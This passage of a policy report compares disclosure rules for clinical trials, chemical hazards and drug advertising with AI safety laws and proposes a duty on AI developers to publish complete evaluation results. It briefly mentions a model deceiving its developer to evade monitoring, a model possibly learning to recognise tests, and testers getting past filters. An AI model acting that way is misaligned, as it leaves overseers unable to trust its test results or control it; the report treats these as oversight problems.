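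The law has large gaps. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that the law did not cover most of the roughly 500,000 studies on the register in 2024, including the earliest human trials of new drugs (phase 1), small feasibility studies of devices, and observational studies. Sponsors can also ask to delay reporting on a product the FDA has not yet approved.

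*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides striking evidence for registration. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

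Kaplan and Irvin looked for other explanations. About 60% of trials in both periods compared the treatment with a placebo, so the later trials were not testing treatments against stronger alternatives more often. Selective publication was an unlikely cause, because nearly all trials of this size are published. Two explanations are harder to rule out. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials.

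Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, which is some evidence that registration made a difference. If researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after the trial, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall, and their data give another reason for caution. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received funding before the register opened, so many were probably under way before anyone could register them. For those trials, registration fixed the outcome measure after the study had begun, though still before publication.

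Comparisons of registered and unregistered trials from the same years show a much smaller difference. Among 1,070 trials presented at American anaesthesia conferences, 67% of those registered prospectively had positive results, compared with 73% of the rest, a gap that chance could explain (*Trial registration of abstracts from the American Society of Anesthesiologists Meetings 2010–2016*). *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* found no significant difference between registered and unregistered acupuncture trials either. These studies are not decisive, because researchers who register may differ from those who don't, but they make it unlikely that registration alone usually has as large an effect as the one in the heart trials.

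### Missing results and unused fines

For its first decade, the 2007 law was so unclear that experts disagreed about which trials it covered. A rule that took effect in January 2017 settled this, and the first results under it were due a year later. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked every trial they could identify as due. By September 2019, sponsors should have posted results for 4,209 trials. They had posted 41% on time and 64% in total, and the on-time rate had not improved since July 2018.

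Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and hospitals, after allowing for other differences between trials. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31% reported on time. Commercial motives therefore cannot explain most of the lateness. Large, experienced sponsors were far more punctual than small ones. But once a trial was overdue, a company was more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported, as one would expect if some companies were hiding bad results.

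The latest official figure is only a little better. In April 2026, the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials that very probably fell under the law had no results on the register. It had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* that the agency did not say what period it had examined, so the figure does not establish a trend.

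The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Lawyers quoted in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) said instead that sponsors often don't know they have to report results or forget the deadline. Both probably happen, but a reminder would help only the sponsors who didn't know or forgot.

The FDA can fine a sponsor up to about $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a year's delay. Turner and colleagues estimate that more than $5 billion in fines has gone uncollected. Yet in July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed only eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021 and no fines. In October, the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, 2026). European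 regulators have also started to enforce their rules, sooner than campaigners expected (GMJ News, *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules*, 2026).

Anyone can search the register for overdue trials, so sponsors cannot count on escaping detection, but the regulator has done little about them. The few notices it sent worked well, according to UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines.

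Sponsors comply better when the FDA has asked for a particular study. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials* (2026) describes research on studies that the agency required, or that companies promised, when it approved a drug. Companies completed them for nearly nine drugs in ten and published most of the results. Unlike sponsors that have abandoned a drug, these companies still have a product on the market and a regulator expecting results.

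### Outcomes switched after registration

A sponsor can register a trial, publish it on time and still report a different outcome from the one it registered. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked for this in every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks of 2015. They compared each article with the plan its authors had filed before the trial began. They counted a change as an error only if the article didn't declare it, since there are often good reasons to change a plan.

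Of 67 trials, 58 had at least one error. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 new outcomes not identified as new, more than five per trial. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, although all five journals endorsed the reporting standard that the trials had broken.

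Most of these errors concerned secondary outcomes, and not all of them made the treatment look better. A broader review, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), estimates that 29% to 37% of studies depart from their registered primary outcome. Many of the articles it drew on did not say whether the change had been disclosed, so the share of undisclosed changes is lower. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, which covers gastroenterology trials, reports that the most common change was to when researchers measured the outcome.

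The direction of the changes is stronger evidence of selective reporting. Goldacre and colleagues cite a review in which switching outcomes favoured statistically significant results in about half of the trials where researchers could judge the effect. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* describes a similar pattern in stroke trials, where missing outcomes tended to accompany negative findings and added outcomes tended to accompany positive ones.

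A register lets people detect outcome switching, but only if someone compares the published paper with the registered plan. Goldacre's team took between one and seven hours to check each trial. In one experiment, sending the registered plan to journals' peer reviewers did not reduce the discrepancies. A published safety policy similarly lets outsiders check an AI developer, as xAI's limit on lying did.

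### Publishing whatever the result

Some journals remove the incentive to switch outcomes by accepting a study, known as a registered report, before it takes place. Reviewers assess the question and the method, and the journal promises to publish whatever the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported each paper's first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

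The difference is too large to be due to chance, but selective publication may not explain all of it. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas, or to repeat an earlier study whose result they doubt. Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that less publication bias and fewer false positives explain part of the difference. Still, it is hard to believe that 96% of honest guesses about human behaviour would be right.

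A register records a researcher's promise, which the researcher can break. With a registered report, the journal also promises to publish the study before either side knows the result. An AI developer could similarly agree with an external evaluator, before a test begins, that the evaluator will publish the result without needing the developer's approval. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026 did not have this independence, because Anthropic could veto the reviews after reading them.

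### Reporting dangerous findings about chemicals

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires companies to report certain findings rather than every study. A company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment, unless it knows that the agency already has adequate information. The information may come from a planned experiment, a medical check on workers or an accident.

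The duty's obvious weakness is that the company decides whether its own finding is alarming enough to report. A regulator can't see that a finding has gone unreported, as it can when a registered trial is overdue. The duty also doesn't require companies to test anything, so it may deter them from looking for hazards.

In 1991, the EPA offered an amnesty to companies that searched their files and handed over studies they should already have reported. These companies would pay fixed penalties of $15,000 for each study of effects on humans and $6,000 for any other study, up to $1 million per company. More than 100 companies took part and submitted more than 10,000 studies and reports.

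The cap on penalties encouraged companies to report more, because once a company had admitted to 67 human studies or 167 others, each further one added nothing to its penalty. The amnesty also covered only what a company handed in, so it was safer to include doubtful cases. Some of the 10,000 documents probably described minor risks that the law did not require companies to report. Even so, the EPA had gone about 14 years without seeing them, and it received them only when it limited the penalties for companies that came forward.

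Companies did not report everything under the amnesty. DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981, it found PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers and in at least one of their babies, which showed that the chemical could cross the placenta. It later found PFOA in local drinking water. The EPA received the 1981 results in 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's documents by suing the company on behalf of a farmer whose cattle were dying.

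DuPont settled with the EPA in 2005 without admitting liability. It paid a $10.25 million penalty, then the largest the agency had obtained in such a proceeding, and agreed to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The total was less than 1% of its profit that year. The prospect of such a settlement is very unlikely to have changed DuPont's decision to stay silent in 1981, especially since the penalty came 24 years later and only because of an unrelated lawsuit.

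A report to a regulator also does little for the public if the regulator doesn't publish it. In 2021, The Intercept reported that the EPA had received at least 1,240 substantial-risk reports since January 2019 but had put only one in its public database. The agency then resumed publication. The FDA is becoming more open about its letters explaining why it will not approve a drug in its present form. *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development* (Studna, 2026) lists these letters among the agency's priorities. Publishing them lets investors and patients check a company's account of why its drug was rejected.

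### Fair balance in drug advertising

A company can meet all of these duties and still advertise only a drug's benefits, so the FDA requires prescription drug advertisements to strike a "fair balance" between information about benefits and information about side effects and other risks. The risk information must be comparable to the benefit information in depth and detail, and about as prominent and readable. An advertisement also breaks the rules if it makes a drug look safer than the evidence shows by citing only the studies that found few side effects.

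Under the rules, a "reminder" advertisement, which names a drug but doesn't say what it treats, need not mention any risks. In securities law terms, leaving out the risks in such an advertisement is a pure omission, while an advertisement that mentions benefits but no risks is a half-truth.

Duchesnay, one of the two companies the FDA wrote to in October 2026, had an earlier dispute with the agency over fair balance. In 2015, Kim Kardashian praised its morning sickness drug, Diclegis, on Instagram. Her post linked to safety information, but the FDA decided that a link could not make up for omitting the risks from the post. Kardashian then published a corrected version that listed them. By that standard, an AI developer could not announce in a launch post that its model was safe and disclose the failed tests only in a linked system card.

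Enforcement has again been patchy, and the rapid list of side effects in American television advertisements gets little attention. Fair balance also relies on the drug's label, which lists the known risks and which the FDA approves after reviewing the trials, before the drug goes on sale. Officials can compare an advertisement with that label. Nobody outside an AI company has an equivalent list for a new model. Officials enforcing a fair-balance rule for AI would at first have to compare the launch post with the developer's own system card, which may be incomplete.

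### Applying these rules to AI evaluations

A drug trial is hard to hide. The newer antidepressant trials had a median of about 440 patients, and doctors, ethics committees and the patients knew about the trials. An engineer can run an AI evaluation overnight without telling anyone, and run it again the next day with a different prompt.

It is also hard to define a single evaluation. If a developer changes the prompt and repeats 200 questions, a register could treat the result as a new evaluation or as another run of the old one. Counting every run would fill the register with trivial entries, but counting only final versions would let the developer discard the runs it disliked.

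Registration is also a weaker safeguard for AI because tests are cheap. A drug company can rarely afford to run a large trial in secret and then register a repeat, but an AI developer can privately try versions of a test until it finds one that the model passes, then register that version and run it officially. The registration would predate the official result but would be worthless as a safeguard. To prevent this, someone would need access to the developer's logs from before the registration.

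*The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results*, an opinion piece by an AI research group, argues that developers should publish sound adverse results but may first repeat a test that had a correctable fault. This exception is sensible because results from a broken scoring program are not evidence about the model, but it also gives developers an excuse to call any unwelcome result faulty. FDA reviewers judge whether a drug trial succeeded, whereas AI developers usually judge their own tests.

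AI developers would need much shorter deadlines. Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and was releasing Mythos 5.1 by September. A developer with 12 months to report would often be reporting on a model most customers had stopped using, although the result could still matter if later models had the same fault.

Registration rules would need almost no changes to suit some AI tests. A trial of biological uplift needs human participants, a fixed plan and months of preparation, so developers run few of them and cannot easily do a practice run first. For the many automated tests, a reporting duty like the one in section 8(e) is more practical, because it applies to a dangerous finding however many tests came before it. The duty would need a more precise trigger than "substantial risk", or developers would judge their own findings as leniently as chemical companies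 did.

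## AI laws and codes tested against selective disclosure

The first laws for developers of the most powerful AI models are milder than those for drug and chemical companies. Drug companies must register their trials, and chemical companies must report alarming findings whether or not they have advertised anything. The AI laws mostly require a developer to write a safety policy, follow it, publish summaries of the tests it runs under it, and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws. The European Union has its AI Act and a code of practice on how to comply with it, and six American companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

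An invented case helps to compare the laws and codes. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion sends its new model 400 requests for help with a biological weapon. The model gives dangerous help twice (0.5%) with its safeguards on and 260 times (65%) with them off. The system card reports the 0.5% figure and adds "We consider the risk of biological misuse to be low", but omits the 65% figure, which indicates how often the model could help someone who had stolen it or defeated its filters.

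| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Signed September 29, 2026 |
| Must developers run tests? | Those in their own policy | Those in their own policy | Those in their own policy | Yes | No particular tests |
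| What must they publish? | Summaries of assessments and results | Summaries of assessments and results | The same, plus a redacted audit report | A summary, where needed to manage the risk | A roadmap for safety controls |
| Must adverse results appear? | In summary, if the policy covers the test | In summary, if the policy covers the test | In summary, if the policy covers the test | In the confidential report | No |
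| Who checks redactions? | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely | The auditor sees the full text | The AI Office sees the full report | Nobody |
| Is a misleading omission an offence? | If it makes a statement about catastrophic risk misleading | Same as California | Same as California | If it makes an answer to the AI Office incomplete or misleading | No |
| Who enforces, and what is the highest penalty? | Attorney general, $1 million per violation | Attorney general, $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general, $1 million, then $3 million | European Commission, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Nobody |

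### California's required summaries

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers of such models with revenue above $500 million. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these large developers to publish and follow a policy on catastrophic risk, called a framework. The framework must describe how they set danger thresholds, test models against them and use outside evaluators, but the law doesn't specify any tests. A developer therefore doesn't have to test a model with safeguards off unless the developer's framework includes that test.

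A large developer must publish summaries of the risk assessments it made under its framework, and their results, by the day it releases a model. It can do this in a system card, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out. The law makes no exception for bad results, but a summary can be very short. A developer could write that the model "has significant biological knowledge without safeguards" and argue that this covered the 65% figure. It doesn't have to state how many runs it did or which version it tested.

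The outcome of the invented case therefore depends on whether the developer's framework required the test with safeguards off. If it did, the card lacks a required result, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. If an engineer ran the test as a side experiment, the reporting duty doesn't apply. A developer can make more of its tests optional by loosening its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

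The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the duty further. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The law therefore does not cover test results showing that a chatbot encourages self-harm, even if those results are severe.

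Incident reports don't fill these gaps. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but most kinds of incident that qualify involve actual harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, which doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. The reports are exempt from public records requests, although the office must publish anonymised totals each year from 2027.

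Large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to a California Legislature analysis. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what developers must tell the public about internal use.

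### Redacted passages and missing ones

California lets a developer redact a required document when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. New York and Illinois copied this clause almost word for word.

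These are sensible rules for redactions, but they apply only to text that was in the document. Omitting a result is easier than redacting it, because a developer that never writes the 65% figure into its system card has redacted nothing, so it doesn't have to give a reason or keep the result.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have helped by requiring large developers to keep records of their tests and results in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. The amended law and the other two states' laws have no such requirement.

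### Misleading statements and good faith

California also forbids frontier developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban applies to blog posts and interviews as well as system cards, and the attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone bought shares or lost money.

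The ban should cover half-truths, since a statement can mislead by what it leaves out. In the invented case, the developer's sentence most open to challenge is "We consider the risk of biological misuse to be low." The developer would have a better defence if the card had given only the 0.5% figure and explained that the safeguards were on. If the card had not mentioned biology, it would contain no statement on the subject to call misleading, and only the reporting duty could apply.

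The law excuses a misleading statement if the developer both honestly believed it and had reasonable grounds for it at the time. A developer might sincerely believe that nobody could defeat its filters or steal its model, but it would have reasonable grounds only if it had good evidence, such as a long series of failed attacks.

An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists this exception among the changes made to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For the developer in the example, $1 million is 0.005% of a year's revenue. The attorney general could treat several statements as separate violations, but it would take a great many for the total to be significant to that developer. The ban also covers developers with revenue of $500 million or less, but they face no penalty under this part of the law because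 the penalty clause mentions only large developers.

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives companies a reason to avoid the subject. This is a fair point about interviews and blog posts, where companies can choose to say nothing. It is weaker for system cards, because large developers have to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

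The attorney general can demand records in an investigation but needs a reason to open one, which an employee could supply. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. An employee who told METR about the 65% figure could not rely on this clause, because it does not cover reports to external evaluators. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill's protections.

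### New York's regulator

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on March 27, 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law. It requires the same summaries and has the same redaction clause and good-faith exception. But it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk and to report an incident within 72 hours.

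The rewrite also changed the ban on misleading the public. According to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, the original law forbade large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in or about their safety documents. The current version mentions only statements. The ban probably still covers half-truths, though a developer's lawyers could argue that the legislature dropped "omissions" on purpose. But the state no longer has to prove that the developer knew its statement was misleading.

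New York's law could become stricter without another vote. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the law gives the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, broad power to make and enforce rules. If that power extends to the contents of the summaries, the department could require developers to publish results with safeguards on next to results with safeguards off, and the invented system card would then plainly break the rules.

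### Illinois's auditor

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York had both considered the idea. A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In New York, negotiators removed an audit requirement after heavy industry lobbying, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

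Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, and any other material they reasonably need. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings.

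The auditor checks compliance with the whole section of the law that contains the reporting duties, including its ban on misleading statements. In the invented case, an auditor could compare the system card with the test log, find the 65% figure, and report that the low-risk statement was misleading. No other American law gives an outsider a regular opportunity to do this.

But the auditor might not look for the 65% figure. The law requires an opinion on whether the developer "substantially complied", and an auditor could form one by confirming that the framework exists, someone is in charge of it and the summaries appeared on time. The unredacted system card would not help, because it never included the figure. The auditor would have to ask for the full list of tests and argue that the list was reasonably necessary.

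The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish it with redactions, and the state also receives the redacted copy. If officials ask for more, the law gives them access to the report "with redactions". However, another clause exempts unredacted copies in their possession from public records requests, so the drafters may have expected officials to obtain some. Annual audits are also infrequent for models that developers replace within months.

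### The EU's confidential reports

The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws that requires developers to test their models regardless of what their own policies promise. Since August 2, 2025, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming), document the results, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025.

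The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice details how developers can comply with the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it complies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

A signatory must send a model report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, by the time it releases the model or, in some cases, shortly afterwards. The report must explain the risk assessment, give the evaluation results, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection makes it harder for the developer to show officials only the best-looking transcripts. The developer can't redact the report unless national security law requires it.

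The code also requires that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* by Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026). The code makes exceptions, including for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed and for a developer that searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. After release, evaluators should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, the one that gave dangerous help in 65% of cases.

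The AI Office would therefore probably learn the 65% figure, either from the model report or from an evaluator, but customers might not. Signatories have to publish only a summary of the model report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They can remove commercially sensitive information from the summary. The EU's rules guard much better than the American states' against developers hiding results from the government, but not against developers hiding them from everyone else.

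The AI Office can also demand documents and test a model itself. The Commission can fine a developer for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to such a demand, but only if officials have thought to ask for the information. Of these laws, this comes closest to punishing an incomplete record as such. If officials asked for every biological evaluation of the model and the developer sent only the one run with safeguards on, the maximum fine would be 3% of $20 billion, or $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

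### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

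The White House published the accord's first deadlines on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by December 31 each company is to hire an auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold its first board review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

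An auditor under the accord might well see the 65% figure while checking the controls and report it to the board. But the dated commitments don't require the company to publish the audit or show it to the government. If the board did nothing, customers would know no more than before. The accord could still make later rules easier to adopt, because the companies will already have auditors who know their systems.

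### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can act without an AI statute because Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a policy the agency issued in 1983, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC presumes that safety claims affect those choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

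The FTC Act's ban on deception covers half-truths, but usually not pure omissions. The FTC made this distinction in a 1984 case against International Harvester, whose petrol tractors could spray hot fuel over a driver who opened the fuel cap. It found the company's silence about the danger unfair but not deceptive. Unfairness is harder to prove, because the agency must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits do not outweigh it.

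A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. POM Wonderful advertised that its pomegranate juice had reduced arterial plaque by 30% in a small study, and kept doing so after larger studies found no such benefit. The FTC ruled that the advertisements were deceptive, and a federal appeals court upheld most of its order in 2015. In 2025, the agency applied the same principle to Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the tool was right 53% of the time in independent tests.

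POM's advertising resembles the hypothetical system card in that both cite a favourable result and omit a contrary one. But the AI developer has a better defence. Its customers use the model with safeguards on, so the 0.5% figure accurately describes the product they buy. The people most at risk from the version without safeguards are third parties, whom consumer law protects only indirectly.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can order the company to stop, and then seek more than $50,000 for each breach of the order. Its power to demand documents may matter more, because the agency can use them to compare public claims with private test logs.

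The agency has begun to use that power on AI developers. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC had confirmed the subpoenas, which were part of an investigation begun that summer into possible consumer protection violations. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and force changes to its models' design.

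Investigators who read the internal records could discover whether the companies left adverse results out of their public documents, which an audit of published reports cannot do. A subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing by either company.

### Federal preemption and enforcement so far

Federal law could displace the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over AI laws his administration considers burdensome. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

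Congress had not acted by July 2026, when Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) described the three state laws as "essentially a national framework". The September accord suggested only that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time. If Congress passes a weaker federal standard, disclosure would suffer most in Illinois, the only state that requires an audit. Illinois has tried to guard against this, partly by letting developers comply with its law by following a federal one only if the federal law also requires independent audits.

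By December 2026, developers could have broken only one of the three state laws, California's. In February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and no penalty appears to have followed. The dispute was possible only because OpenAI had disclosed the problem in its safety report.

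The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2, 2026, and does not appear to have done so yet. How strictly it interprets "incomplete" may not be clear for years, because officials must first request information, compare the answer with other evidence and hear the developer's defence.

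## Designing a completeness duty and answering the objections

A completeness duty legally requires anyone who publishes a safety result to also publish any other results needed to keep it from misleading people. No current AI law contains a full completeness duty, but most of its parts already exist in laws on other subjects or in proposals for AI. The difficulty is combining them so that a developer cannot comply and still mislead people.

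Suppose a developer plans twelve evaluations of whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and enters all twelve in a register before starting. Nine produce reassuring results, two produce worrying ones, and the developer abandons the last. On launch day it announces, "We consider the biological risk from this model to be low."

### Claims that start the duty

The simplest trigger for the duty is any public safety claim. This follows the securities rule on half-truths, which also applies only when a company speaks. The claim doesn't have to include a number. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. Readers can judge that comparison only if they have both models' results, so the duty should also cover the older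 model's results.

The announcement in the example clearly triggers the duty. To avoid this, a press officer might instead write, "We tested this model extensively for biological risks." That sentence gives no conclusion, but most readers would infer that the tests went well, so implied results should trigger the duty too. The rule should be more lenient for unscripted remarks. Regulation FD gives a company about a day to publish information that an executive has disclosed by accident, and a developer could have the same time to publish the missing results or withdraw the remark.

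### Results that belong together

The duty should cover results on the same model and risk as the developer's claim when fairness requires people to read them together with it. This fairness condition comes from the evidence rules on partial statements and partly disclosed records. A developer making a broader claim would have to publish more results with it. All twelve evaluations would fall within the duty. A poor score on a cyberattack test would fall outside it unless the developer had called the model "safe" without saying in what respect.

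The definition of "the same model" needs some flexibility, because developers test many versions during training. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators look for worrying behaviour that rises during training and then falls sharply. A sudden fall might mean that training fixed the problem, or that the model learned to recognise the test. If the developer publishes only the final score, readers cannot consider the second possibility, so fairness would require it to publish the earlier scores as well.

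A developer could still bury the two adverse results in a thousand pages. The rules on adjusted profits and drug advertisements deal with this by requiring equal prominence. Under a similar rule, the developer would have to state in the launch post itself that nine evaluations supported the claim, two did not, and it stopped one. A standard table could list each evaluation in its own row.

Each row should include the margin of error. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. Without such ranges, nine small favourable tests could appear to outweigh two large adverse ones.

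### A register with two sources

Each entry in the register would give the model version, the state of its safeguards, the measure, the danger threshold and the planned number of runs. Clinical trial registers are the obvious precedent, but they rely heavily on sponsors to enter their own trials. European food law adds a useful check. Since March 2021, when a company commissions a study to support an application for a product such as a pesticide, both the company and the laboratory have had to notify the European Food Safety Authority, which can compare the two notices. If the company leaves a notified study out of its application without a good reason, the application is not valid.

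External evaluators could file the second notice for AI tests. For tests that a developer runs itself, the nearest equivalent is the computer log.

Developers would object that a public register would reveal information about unreleased models to rivals. Entries could stay sealed until launch. A developer could also file a digital fingerprint of each plan, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document. Rivals would learn almost nothing from the fingerprints. At launch, the developer would have to produce every plan. If it had filed twelve fingerprints but produced only eleven plans, it would be clear that one was missing.

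A developer could evade a completeness duty by calling a test informal research. Engineers try things on models all day, so requiring a form for each attempt would be absurd. The law could instead bar developers from using unregistered results to support public safety claims, much as leading medical journals refused to publish unregistered trials. A developer that wanted to advertise a good score would then have to register the test before running it.

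A developer could still rehearse a test in private before registering it, so each registry entry should list earlier runs of the same or a similar test, and inspectors should be able to check that list against the logs. Dangerous findings from informal work need a separate rule like the one for chemicals. The developer should have to send the regulator any result that crosses its own danger threshold, whatever it calls the test. This rule wouldn't cover something alarming that an engineer sees but never writes down. Whistleblower protection would probably help more in that case.

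### Hazardous detail

The two adverse results in the example raise different problems. In one test, the model without safeguards corrected faulty laboratory instructions 71% of the time, above the developer's danger threshold of 60%. In the other, testers used a new technique to get past the filters in 62 of 200 attempts (31%), and the developer has not yet fixed the flaw.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, has proposed tiers for this kind of information. In its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the public tier includes a study's research question, general method, main findings and limitations. Governments, other developers and trusted researchers would also receive detailed methods and full descriptions of the threat. Specific vulnerabilities and private datasets would stay with the developer and others responsible for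 safeguards, sometimes including government agencies. The developer might share a vulnerability more widely after fixing it or after a set period, such as 12 months.

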